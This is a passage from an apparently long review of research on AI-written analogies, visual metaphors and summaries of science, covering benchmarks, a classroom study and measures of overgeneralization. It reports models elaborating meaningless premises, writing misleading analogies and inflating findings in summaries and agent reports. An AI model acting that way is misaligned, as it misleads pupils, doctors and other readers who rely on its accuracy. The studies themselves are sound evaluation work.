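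Sato tried only one incompatible pair and suggests others for future work, such as law and mythology. The sensible pair scored low, but there Sato asked for technical factors, which a model can supply from ordinary knowledge about materials and tools. Even so, o3's own replies scored slightly higher on that pair than on the tarot comparison (2.70 against 2.60). The results support the modest conclusion that some models in 2025 would elaborate a baseless scientific project at length when a user asked them to.

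### Newer models and other nonsense

Nobody seems to have repeated the tarot experiment on newer models, but BullshitBench v2 is a larger test of a similar weakness. According to Arena, a website that compares AI models, Peter Gostev built it from 100 questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics to ask something meaningless. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and they agree on about 80% of replies.

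Across 88 configurations, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three judges, had the highest rate. GPT-5.4 reached 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, so not all newer models reliably rejected bad questions. Extra reasoning time did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. This would fit DeepSeek-R1's high score in Sato's experiment, although o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also reasoning models, had the two lowest scores.

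Sato's ranking does not fully hold on the nonsense questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most restrained model on the tarot prompt, challenged only 20% of them, compared with 26% for o3 and 12% for GPT-4o. One reason may be that the tests reward different behaviour. A pseudonymous blog post, Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, describes a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this "is not a standard legal term", then proposed a definition and built a scoring scheme on it. All three judges gave it zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much the same with tarot, objecting first and then helping, and o3 gave it some of the lowest hallucination scores in the experiment. Whether such a reply is a failure depends on the use. A novelist could use a made-up legal measure, but a company secretary who copied the scoring scheme into a report to the board would be in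 trouble, even though the model had said the term was not standard.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, tried to measure permitted and unsupported invention separately. They gave 79 models the same 80 creative tasks, such as improvising a repair from a fixed list of tools or mapping one domain onto another. A program scored every answer twice, without using a language model as judge, once for new ideas that the prompt allowed and once for content that the prompt did not support. For analogies, the second score included "false transfer", in which a model states something true only of the source as a fact about the target.

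Models that were better at mapping analogies made fewer false transfers. The rank correlation was −0.72 or −0.81, depending on the version of the scores (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Some of this correlation is probably built in, because the version that gives −0.81 subtracts a hallucination score from the imagination score. Across all the tasks, the correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.41 when the program scored the answers, but only −0.14 when two people rated them. The study therefore only weakly supports its conclusion that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, though it does count against the view that a model has to hallucinate more to be more imaginative.

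### Pictures of abstract words

Image generators face a version of the same task. An abstract idea such as loyalty has no visible form, so a model has to join it to something that does. In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) asked six image generators to depict 150 abstract Chinese words, one at a time, without any text in the picture. Each model made three images per word, for a total of 2,700.

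To judge them, the researchers started from dictionary definitions. A language model broke each definition into parts and drafted questions about what an image should show, and seven graduate students in linguistics corrected the questions and set their weights. A vision model, Qwen3.6-27B, then answered every question about an image with 0 (not expressed), 0.5 (partly expressed) or 1 (fully expressed):

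score = sum of (weight × answer) / sum of weights

An image passes if it scores at least 0.6. The illustrative questions for "loyalty" are whether the image shows a lasting relationship, whether one party gives the other sustained support, whether the relation has a direction, whether something such as linked hands signals a bond, and whether the image avoids showing betrayal. Suppose these questions have weights of 2, 3, 1, 1 and 1. A picture of two friends standing side by side might get half credit for the relationship, full credit for the absence of betrayal, and none for the rest. It would score (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25 and fail, however attractive it was.

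The researchers also chose 30 pairs of closely related words, such as "oath" and "promise". They gave another vision model an image and both words from a pair, and asked it to pick the word the image was meant to show. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Images that passed | Right word picked from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 83.3% |
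| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 76.1% |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 90.6% |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 72.8% |

Words for communication between people were the hardest. "Dream" averaged 0.98 across the models and "excuse" only 0.17, presumably because an excuse depends on what somebody says and why. GPT-Image-2 achieved its high pass rate partly by using stock symbols. It repeatedly drew rings and hearts for "marriage" and a bird in flight for "freedom". These symbols are not errors, but a designer who wants a new idea would gain little from a second attempt.

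The pass rates come from an automatic judge that agreed only loosely with people. On a sample of 90 images, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.362, while different people's scores correlated with each other at 0.622. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the models in a different order. The gap between 90.4% and 12.7% is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

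### Visual metaphors

A prompt for a visual metaphor can name both ideas, which gives the image generator more information. For *Blending Concepts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest, including advertisements and editorial illustrations. With a language model's help, they recorded each picture's source, target and meaning and how its parts correspond, and human annotators corrected the records. They then wrote a short prompt for each picture, giving the two ideas and the intended message but not what to draw, and tested 11 models on these prompts.

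A vision model answered multiple-choice questions about each new image at four levels: whether the two ideas were recognisable, whether the image combined them in the intended way, whether it conveyed the intended message, and whether each part of the source corresponded to the right part of the target. Every question included the option "cannot be determined".

All 11 models scored higher on the message than on the way of combining the ideas or on the correspondences. The best model overall, GPT Image 1.5, scored 97.6%, 78.1% and 76.5% on the three measures, and the weakest, OmniGen2, scored 77.1%, 48.1% and 49.1%. The models had the most trouble with metaphors that replace one thing with another, such as a tree in place of a lamp's bulb. Only 18.9% of the images for these metaphors used replacement, compared with a success rate of nearly 70% for metaphors that merge two objects or set them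 side by side. The models usually drew both objects instead of leaving one for the viewer to infer.

A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the models in almost the same order. After adjusting for how common each answer was, the automatic judge's agreement with five human annotators on 200 images was about 84% for the message and 71% for the way of combining. So the judge is least reliable on one of the levels where the models score worst. Prompts that described the picture in detail raised GPT Image 1.5's score on correspondences from 76.5% to 90.6%, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding what to draw.

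### Failing to show an idea and showing a false one

A low score in either benchmark does not necessarily mean that an image is misleading. Qwen-Image failed 87% of the time on the dictionary questions, yet its pictures gave the best results when a model had to choose between two related words. They apparently contained enough clues to identify the right word without showing most of what it means. When a prompt asked for a cigarette beside a handgun-shaped shadow, several models merged the cigarette and the gun into one object. Those images departed from the request but still conveyed that smoking kills.

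Other failures are closer to falsehood. For "oath" and "promise", the judge picked the right word only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. An oath is a solemn, public commitment and most promises are not, so a picture of a ceremony could give someone learning the word "promise" the wrong idea. A picture of betrayal under the title "loyalty" would be worse. The rubric includes a question to catch this, but with the weights supposed above, an image that failed only that question would still score 7/8 in total and pass easily.

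A high score also does not show that the idea in the picture is true. Chen and colleagues compare each image with the metaphor in the prompt but do not check whether the metaphor is sound. If a teacher asked for a picture of the atom as a solar system, a perfect drawing would earn full marks at all four levels and still mislead the class.

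## AI-written analogies in a high school

An analogy has to be tried on a class to find out whether it misleads them. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried analogies from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, at a high school in China. They began with a written test and then used the analogies in ordinary lessons. The Shao who wrote *New sources of inaccuracy?* is a different person.

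### Thirty analogies, sixteen of them correct

The researchers picked ten concepts from physics and biology textbooks and had GPT-4o write three analogies for each. Their instructions were close to Gentner's theory: the objects on the two sides should have little in common, the relations should be very similar, and the source should be familiar from everyday life. Three of the researchers then looked for errors independently, compared notes and settled on four types. With invented examples, these are:

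- **Analogy object paradox.** The source conflicts with physical laws or common sense, as when a river in the analogy flows uphill.
- **Inappropriate analogy.** The source makes sense but does not match the concept, so it creates a misconception. This is a false mapping, like the electron in its orbit.
- **Object confusion.** One object plays different parts in different places. A guard might stand for an antibody in one sentence and for a virus in the next.
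- **Logical contradiction.** The text contradicts itself.

Only 16 of the 30 analogies were free of errors, and the other 14 had 23 errors between them. The researchers then added four rules to the prompt, one against each type of error. They told GPT-4o not to force similarities that do not exist, to keep to scientific laws and common sense, to give each object one role and not to contradict itself. Finally, they had the model choose the best of its three attempts at each concept.

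| | First prompt (30) | With added rules (30) | Model's own choices (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy object paradox | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Inappropriate analogy | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Object confusion | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Logical contradiction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 16 (53%) | 16 (53%) | 6 (60%) |

The extra rules did not change the total. This is not very surprising, because a rule against false similarities helps only if the model can identify them.

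Shao and colleagues count the 60% as an improvement, but choosing at random would have given five or six correct analogies out of ten. If the errors had been independent, about nine of the ten concepts would have had at least one correct attempt to choose from. The errors were probably not independent, since physics seems to have been much harder than biology, so GPT-4o may have had no correct attempt to choose for some concepts.

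All five of the chosen biology analogies were sound. In physics, three were wrong, one was correct but required pupils to imagine things that do not exist, and one was an example rather than an analogy. That leaves seven of the ten without an error, not six, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. With only five concepts per subject, a gap this large between the subjects would arise by chance about one time in six.

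There are reasons to think the gap is real, though. The school's physics teacher pointed out that GPT-4o tried to find a counterpart for every feature of a concept. In nuclear fission, a chain reaction resembles a row of falling dominoes, but nothing in everyday life resembles the conversion of mass into energy, so an analogy that includes it will be forced. Shao and colleagues add that physics textbooks contain more formulas and fewer analogies for a model to learn from.

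### The pupils' test

The test covered four concepts that the pupils had not yet studied. The biology analogies, for blood sugar regulation and the immune response, were sound. The researchers used the correct but imaginary analogy for wave-particle duality and deliberately used a wrong one for nuclear fission and fusion.

Forty-nine pupils aged 15 to 17 each received 20 multiple-choice questions, five per concept, and one of two randomly assigned handouts. One handout contained only the textbook explanations, while the other put GPT-4o's analogy before each explanation. The pupils had 25 minutes and rated their confidence in their answers on a five-point scale. The researchers excluded five pupils who left more than five questions blank, which left 44, with 22 in each group.

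In biology, the pupils with analogies scored higher (p = 0.042). If the analogies had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time. On three of the ten biology questions, these pupils' share of right answers was more than 25 percentage points higher. In physics there was no clear gain, and pupils who read the wrong analogy for fission and fusion did no better on any of the five questions about it.

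The researchers interviewed four pupils from the analogy group, who all gave the same explanation. They said the textbook's physics passages were short enough to understand directly, whereas the biology passages were long, and an analogy helped them get an overview and find the key terms. But the physics analogies were also worse, and physics scores were higher to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The test cannot separate these explanations. The p-value for biology is also only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the study ran many such comparisons.

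### A sound analogy with a missing part

The analogy seems to have made pupils less likely to answer one question about the immune response correctly. The share of right answers was 27 percentage points lower among pupils who had read it, a difference of six pupils in a group of 22.

According to the textbook, antigen-presenting cells, such as B cells, recognise antigens, the foreign molecules that set off an immune response. Plasma cells release antibodies, which eliminate the antigens. GPT-4o's analogy had a counterpart for releasing antibodies but none for recognising antigens, and some of the pupils who had read it chose answers implying that plasma cells recognise antigens.

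A defence has to spot an intruder before it can fight him, so a pupil who has been told only about the fighter may well assume that the fighter does the spotting too. None of the four error types covers an omission like this, so by their own definitions the researchers were right to put this analogy in their best category, "correct and satisfying".

The pupils' handout also contained the textbook explanation, which included the missing information. But two of the four interviewed pupils said they read the analogy first and did not go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) lists this kind of over-reliance among the risks it collected from 70 empirical studies of language models in education.

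One question is weak evidence, and among 20 questions one or two large differences could arise by chance. The same analogy may even have helped with two other questions about the immune response (p = 0.067 for each). Still, chance would not explain why the wrong answers matched what the analogy left out.

Omissions of this kind are probably common. *Exploring AI-powered Multimodal Analogies for Science Education*, a 2024 workshop paper by Sehgal, Bhavya and colleagues, presents 30 illustrated analogies for biology. One compares a plant's cell wall to castle walls that keep invaders out, but leaves out that real cell walls let some molecules through. When the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, criticise the picture, it suggested adding small gates to show this, so a second model can catch at least some omissions.

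### Confidence and accuracy

Pupils with analogies were more confident than the others in both subjects. Among the four concepts, the difference was clearest for wave-particle duality (p = 0.025), where the analogy had no significant effect on accuracy. On one question about blood sugar, pupils with analogies were also more confident (p = 0.034), but accuracy did not differ (p = 1).

Shao and colleagues call this overconfidence, a word that fits physics better than biology, where accuracy rose along with confidence. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in both groups, as the correlation between them within each concept never exceeded 0.2 in either direction. This was true even for pupils who had only the textbook, so the analogies did not cause the pupils' poor sense of what they knew.

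Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) found something similar in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, which did not focus on analogies. Their 85 participants learned with one of several chatbot designs. Those who used the standard chatbot felt they understood a great deal but had learned the least. A design that gave guided hints produced the largest gains.

This affects how to interpret the best evidence in favour of AI analogies. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,718 moments of student confusion in logs from a university course where students could consult an AI tutor. If the tutor's reply contained an analogy, comparison or example, the student was more likely to show understanding in the next message. Longer replies were associated with less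 understanding and more renewed confusion.

The finding is encouraging, but it is only an association and does not separate analogies from worked examples such as snippets of code. A language model also judged whether students understood. It accepted correct uses of the concept, but also remarks such as "that makes sense", which an overconfident student would write too.

### What the teachers changed

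In the second half of their study, Shao and colleagues gave the analogies to a physics teacher and a biology teacher. In interviews beforehand, both had found many of GPT-4o's analogies too complicated or unnecessary, and both advised against covering a whole concept with one analogy. The researchers therefore had the model write some of the new analogies about a single aspect of a concept.

Each teacher taught the same two classes of 25 pupils for a week, with three lessons per class, so there were twelve lessons in all. One class heard AI-written analogies and the other had its usual lessons. The teachers received 13 analogies, used six and altered three of those.

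The teachers had other reasons besides accuracy for changing the analogies. GPT-4o had compared antibodies to security guards who "detect and eliminate intruders". The biology teacher had the guards capture the intruders instead, then hand them to the police or give them a stern lecture. This is closer both to what real guards do and to what an antibody does when it binds to a virus. However, nothing in the immune system corresponds to a stern lecture, so pupils still had to ignore part of the analogy. To explain how physicists break a motion into tiny intervals, the physics teacher replaced a jigsaw puzzle with the pixels of a screen, because pupils know screens better.

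The biology teacher also dropped an analogy because it clashed with another in the same lesson. The teacher wanted to explain several functions of proteins and chose a conveyor belt as the analogy for transporting substances. GPT-4o had compared proteins that speed up reactions to a high-speed lift, but a lift transports things too, so pupils might confuse the two functions. A reviewer who saw each analogy separately would have had no reason to object.

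The biology teacher also rejected GPT-4o's comparison between combining building materials and the reaction that joins amino acids into a protein. The comparison leaves out the water molecule that each join releases. But it gave the teacher an idea for a better one, in which builders knock down two walls to join three classrooms in a row, just as the reaction removes two water molecules to join three amino acids. Pupils can count the walls and the water molecules to see how the two processes match.

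Both teachers reported better results in the class with analogies. That class scored nearly 20% higher on a ten-question physics homework. The physics teacher attributed the gap to the two hardest questions, on which the other class confused average with instantaneous velocity. GPT-4o had compared average velocity to a video and instantaneous velocity to a snapshot, and the teacher had used this analogy unchanged. In biology, most pupils in the analogy class could summarise what proteins do, while many in the other class copied phrases from the textbook. The biology teacher saw no clear difference on simpler topics.

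These results are promising but weak as evidence. The teachers knew which class had the analogies and may have taught it with more enthusiasm. The paper reports the homework results in the teachers' words, without a statistical test. The study also compared analogies with no analogies, so it cannot show that GPT-4o's were any better than ones the teachers might have written.

The researchers then built a program that generates analogies for lesson planning, and six teachers from five schools, including the original two, tried it for a week. Each teacher produced between 15 and 42 analogies and marked 40% to 80% of them as useful, inspiring or worth refining, and the rest as useless. All six said they improved analogies to suit their lessons, but only two edited any in the program, one analogy each. The others said they worked in their own notes. One teacher preferred to generate new analogies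 until a good one appeared. Shao and colleagues worry that a school could not tell from the program's records whether a teacher had checked an analogy or just accepted it. The trial did not measure whether the analogies that teachers kept were correct.

The biology teacher saved some of the bad analogies, uncorrected, so that pupils could look for the errors.

### How strong is the case against self-study?

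Shao and colleagues conclude that AI-written analogies are not yet suitable for pupils studying alone. They would allow only analogies that teachers have reviewed, and would follow them with questions that pupils need the textbook to answer.

The pupils' test supports this conclusion only modestly. It involved 44 pupils at one school, and overall those with analogies did at least as well as those without. The researchers included the wrong analogy deliberately, so the test does not show how often pupils would meet one. But one wrong analogy in four is a lower share than GPT-4o produced by itself, so the researchers did not exaggerate the problem. The test also did not closely resemble studying alone with a chatbot. Pupils could not ask follow-up questions, which might have helped them, but they had an accurate textbook passage beside every analogy, which a chatbot user may not have.

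The error rate provides stronger support, but it depends on the standard used to judge the analogies. *ANVIL* (Noviello, Birillo and Migut, 2026) also used GPT-4o, in a system that turns analogies for computer science into animations. Eleven educators rated nine of the analogies, mostly as strong or very strong. GPT-5.2 then judged a larger set of 50 and rated 92% as having acceptable correspondences and 88% as covering enough of the concept.

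The scoring probably explains much of the difference from Shao's 53%. Shao and colleagues failed an analogy for a single error. In ANVIL, the judge rates each correspondence from 1 (misleading) to 4 (robust), and the program averages the ratings and rounds the result. An analogy with three robust correspondences and one misleading one averages 3.25, which rounds to 3 and passes. The coverage score works the same way, so an analogy that leaves out one property in four can also pass. That may be good enough for a teacher who wants a first draft, but the misleading correspondence could seriously confuse a pupil working alone.

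ANVIL also requires GPT-4o to find a counterpart for every property in a concept's definition. This should prevent omissions like the one about plasma cells, but the physics teacher in China blamed the same practice for forced comparisons. It is probably safer to match fewer properties and say which ones the analogy leaves out.

Turning a good written analogy into a picture can make it less effective. In computing, a stack is a store in which a program can reach only the top item. ANVIL presented it as a pile of pancakes, and teachers objected that the animation showed the whole pile at once, which weakened the idea that the program can't reach anything below the top.

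### Students' own analogies

If AI analogies are unreliable, pupils could write their own. Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics*, compared student-written and AI-generated analogies at a large American university in spring 2024. The topic was the Morse potential curve, which shows how the potential energy of two atoms depends on the distance between them. The energy is lowest at one distance, where the pair is most stable. The atoms repel each other when they are closer than that and attract each other when they are farther apart, though the attraction fades as the distance grows.

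The researchers analysed the work of 839 students. Each student explained the curve in language for second graders, who are about seven years old, and then had a chatbot do the same. Analogies appeared in 39% of the students' explanations and 96% of the chatbots'. But when students were asked to explain the curve through an everyday interest of their own, such as basketball or beekeeping, 96% of them wrote an analogy, so students can write analogies but often don't unless asked.

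These figures count all analogies, sound or not. Sirnoorkar and colleagues did not systematically check the chatbots' accuracy. They say the analogies looked relatively correct in a preliminary analysis, unlike those in Shao's study, but that this needs more work.

The published examples vary in quality. One chatbot described two friends playing tug-of-war who feel happier as they approach each other, until they find the perfect distance. It didn't explain what happens if they move even closer, so it left out the repulsion, which is half of what the curve shows. Another used a rubber band for the attraction and magnets for the repulsion. This covers both halves, but a rubber band pulls harder the further it stretches, whereas atoms far enough apart hardly attract each other.

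A student's analogy represented this better. Friends who see too much of each other get annoyed, friends who have been apart for a while want to meet, and friends who have not met for years drift away. But another student compared the curve to the plot of a story, with the climax where potential energy "peaks", which turns the curve upside down. A chatbot made the same mistake in a technical explanation with no analogy, putting a maximum at the equilibrium distance. Students' analogies evidently need checking too, but a teacher who reads them at least learns what the student has misunderstood. Several students also said the exercise had exposed gaps in their own knowledge.

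### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the Chinese study with a newer one. The closest thing to an update on accuracy is *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026), which tested 12 models, many of them small or cheap. In one task, a model received the parts of two systems in random order and had to pair them all correctly. The best model, Grok-4-Fast, did so in 78% of cases. In earlier work, GPT-4 did so in 62% of cases and people in 86%.

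Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded analogies that the models wrote themselves on a scale from 1 to 3. The analogies averaged 2.46 for making intuitive sense but only 1.84 for having sound correspondences. This fits the worry that analogies sound better than they are, although Claude may have graded soundness more strictly. The seven human graders also agreed least on soundness, both with one another and with Claude.

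The pairing task, like the tests of visual metaphors, does not check whether the comparison itself is sound. Barakat and Kochmar even use the atom and the solar system as an example of a correct answer, pairing electrons with planets and energy levels with orbital distances.

Bernstein and Sibia (2026), in *Flawed but Memorable*, had two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, explain two programming concepts through the hobbies of ten computing students. They then listened as the students criticised the analogies. A researcher had chosen each analogy for its coverage and clarity, without editing it or requiring it to be sound. The study therefore gives no error rate, but it shows that strong models still produce false mappings.

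One of the concepts was recursion, in which a program solves a problem by calling itself on smaller and smaller versions of it until one is trivial. An analogy compared this to a badminton rally. But a rally does not shrink with each shot and has no fixed end, so it is more like a loop, as one student objected. The student suggested golf instead, where each stroke should leave a shorter distance to the hole.

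The other concept was the linked list, a chain of items in which each item points to the next and the last points to nothing. For a fan of the pirate comic *One Piece*, a model compared the items to islands, each with a compass that points only to the next island. In the model's analogy, the voyage ended at the last island. The fan pointed out that in the comic the route leads back to the first island. Such a route matches a circular list, a different structure.

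Bernstein and Sibia conclude that checking an analogy requires knowing both the concept and the thing it is compared to. Many students starting a topic don't yet know the concept, and a teacher checking a personalised analogy may not know the thing it is compared to. A computer science teacher could confirm everything the pirate analogy says about linked lists and still miss the error, which is about the geography of a comic.

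## Chatbot summaries that overstate scientific findings

The analogy about plasma cells misled pupils through what it left out, and a summary can do the same. When a model shortens a scientific paper, it often drops the words that limit whom a result applies to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. The summaries came from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek.

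Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, 100 from four leading medical journals and 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles, which human experts had also summarised.

### Three ways to widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes. A finding about particular people can become a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". A result can move from the past tense to the present, which suggests that it holds beyond the study. Or a finding can turn into a recommendation. These sentence pairs are invented illustrations:

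| Change | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the sample dropped | Of the 120 nurses we studied, 70 slept longer with earplugs. | Nurses sleep longer with earplugs. |
| Past to present tense | Earplugs improved sleep in most of the nurses. | Earplugs improve sleep in most nurses. |
| Finding to recommendation | Nurses who wore earplugs slept longer. | Hospitals should give nurses earplugs. |

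Two researchers recorded whether each text contained at least one of these kinds of broad claim. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts and largely agreed with the first two. They judged only whether a summary made broader claims than its source, not whether the evidence justified those claims.

The three categories overlap heavily, because a generic is in the present tense by definition and a recommendation usually is. The paper gives separate counts for the four older models. In every condition, the number of summaries that introduced a broad claim where the abstract had none equals the number that moved from past to present tense, so the overall score seems to depend almost entirely on tense. In one published example, a DeepSeek summary kept the restriction to adults with obesity and changed little more than "was associated" to "is associated". By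 contrast, "the drug lowered blood pressure" would not count as broad, even if the trial had included only men over sixty.

### Rates by model

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
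|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's best-known figure, 73%, is the difference between LLaMA 3.3's 93 summaries and the 20 abstracts. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, described it as the share of cases in which models "produce inaccurate conclusions". But the study measured breadth rather than accuracy, and the figure comes from one model, one prompt and one kind of text. The study found that six of ten models had exaggerated, but the release's headline uses the present tense and would count as a broad claim by the study's own criteria.

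The results for general science were quite different, with almost no net change. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the totals shows that 88 of the other 100 abstracts already contained a broad claim. After a simple request, the older models produced between 83 and 91 broad summaries of them. The newer models summarised only medical texts. Medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, so a model summarising their abstracts has much more room to depart from it.

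Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, which is clearly true of ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 produced fewer broad summaries than GPT-4 Turbo after a simple request. The number of broad summaries rose from 19 to 40 across the Claude models, but none of these models differed significantly from the abstracts.

More surprisingly, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a broad claim by a factor of 1.9 overall, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test the idea. Another possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries, which the analysis did not control for. A summary was counted as broad if it contained even one broad claim, so a longer summary would be more likely to count even if its individual sentences were no worse.

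The researchers suspect that models learn to broaden claims by training on scientists' own writing, which does the same. They also suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound confident and widely applicable. Such a preference would encourage overstatement much as exams encourage guessing, but the study did not examine how any model was trained.

### Compared with human summaries

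The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, a service in which medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. They did not contain significantly more broad claims than the articles themselves. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did, and the odds ratio between the models and the human writers was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If p is the share of summaries with a broad claim, then

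odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds for models / odds for human writers

Both the paper and the press release say models were nearly five times as likely to make broad claims, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio, in this case 4.85. If 30% of the human summaries made a broad claim, their odds would be 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The models' odds would be 4.85 × 0.43 = 2.08, and their share would be 2.08/3.08, or 68%, which is a little over twice the human share. The gap is still large, but Journal Watch is a demanding comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, for example, have stronger reasons to hype research and may overgeneralise more.

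### Words from the source, but not the conclusion

One of the medical abstracts reported a 26-week trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Both weekly doses tested controlled blood sugar better than a placebo. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary took the drug, the patients and the improvement in blood sugar from the abstract but left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, so a doctor might take it to cover years of treatment, which the trial did not study.

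A summary can overstate a finding without adding a word, because a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. Cutting "night-shift" from "night-shift nurses slept longer" leaves a claim about all nurses, which may be false. Deliberately less specific answers are safer only because they avoid cuts that broaden the claim.

A summary can also overstate findings by combining true statements. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes an AI-written report that said three techniques together would keep very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique could cut costs in particular settings, but none of the sources included a test of all three together.

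This is also why such errors can get past a fact-checker. A study of night-shift nurses neither proves nor disproves a claim about all nurses, so a check for contradictions finds nothing. *SciZoom* (2026), a test set of machine-learning papers, found that one-line summaries contradicted the longer abstract in under 0.4% of cases. That rate is reassuring about contradictions, but it doesn't measure how often summaries broaden a finding's scope. Asking a second model whether the source supports a claim is a better test, yet *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning research papers into policy briefs, found that models often marked overstated claims as fully supported.

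### When a broader claim is justified

Some broad claims are reasonable. If ten large trials agree, "the drug lowers blood pressure" is better science than a list of ten past-tense results, and a patient wants to know what the drug does now. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this but argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should still get what the text claims.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to using abstracts as the standard for judging summaries. Grawitch argues that abstracts are the most cautious part of a paper, and that scientists routinely go further in the discussion section, where they interpret their results. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. The study therefore detects departures from an abstract's wording, but it cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

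The objection is right that nobody knows how many of LLaMA 3.3's 93 broad summaries would mislead a doctor. Its claim about abstracts is more doubtful. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to judge how strongly papers stated their main result, and the model usually rated the abstract as stronger than the discussion. The study used a single model and a few journals from one publisher, and it measured strength, which is not quite the same as breadth. Still, it suggests that a summary that goes beyond an abstract may be adding to a text that is already confident.

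Authors also overstate their own results, and even a faithful summary would repeat the overstatement. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares claims in machine-learning papers with the evidence in those papers, because they found that authors often favour bold statements over rigour.

The practical effect of the change in wording depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought the generic versions applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most of the scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A scientist may therefore read "statins reduce the risk" with reservations that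 a patient doesn't have, so the same summary could mislead the patient but not the scientist.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that a summary should be judged less by how much it removes than by whether a reader can still recover the missing context. "Lowered blood pressure in a trial of older men" omits almost everything about the trial, but a 30-year-old woman can see from it that she needs to look further. She would have no reason to if the summary read only "lowers blood pressure".

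### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. Larger studies of related problems have since found that overstatement persists, though it varies a lot between developers.

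Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty rather than scope. One model rewrote a text, and another judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. On 240 pairs of texts, the judge agreed with the human consensus better than the average person did. On 500 academic abstracts, five models, most of them small, made claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they made them less certain. However, the researchers had not fully validated the method for whole documents.

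They also had larger models rewrite single scientific findings as news. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the findings more certain and about 20% less certain. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 32% and 24%, but for GPT-5.4 they were 15% and 31%.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. Their program extracted each report's main conclusions, gathered evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and scored every conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the claim was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. These are the results on the largest of four sets of questions:

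| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
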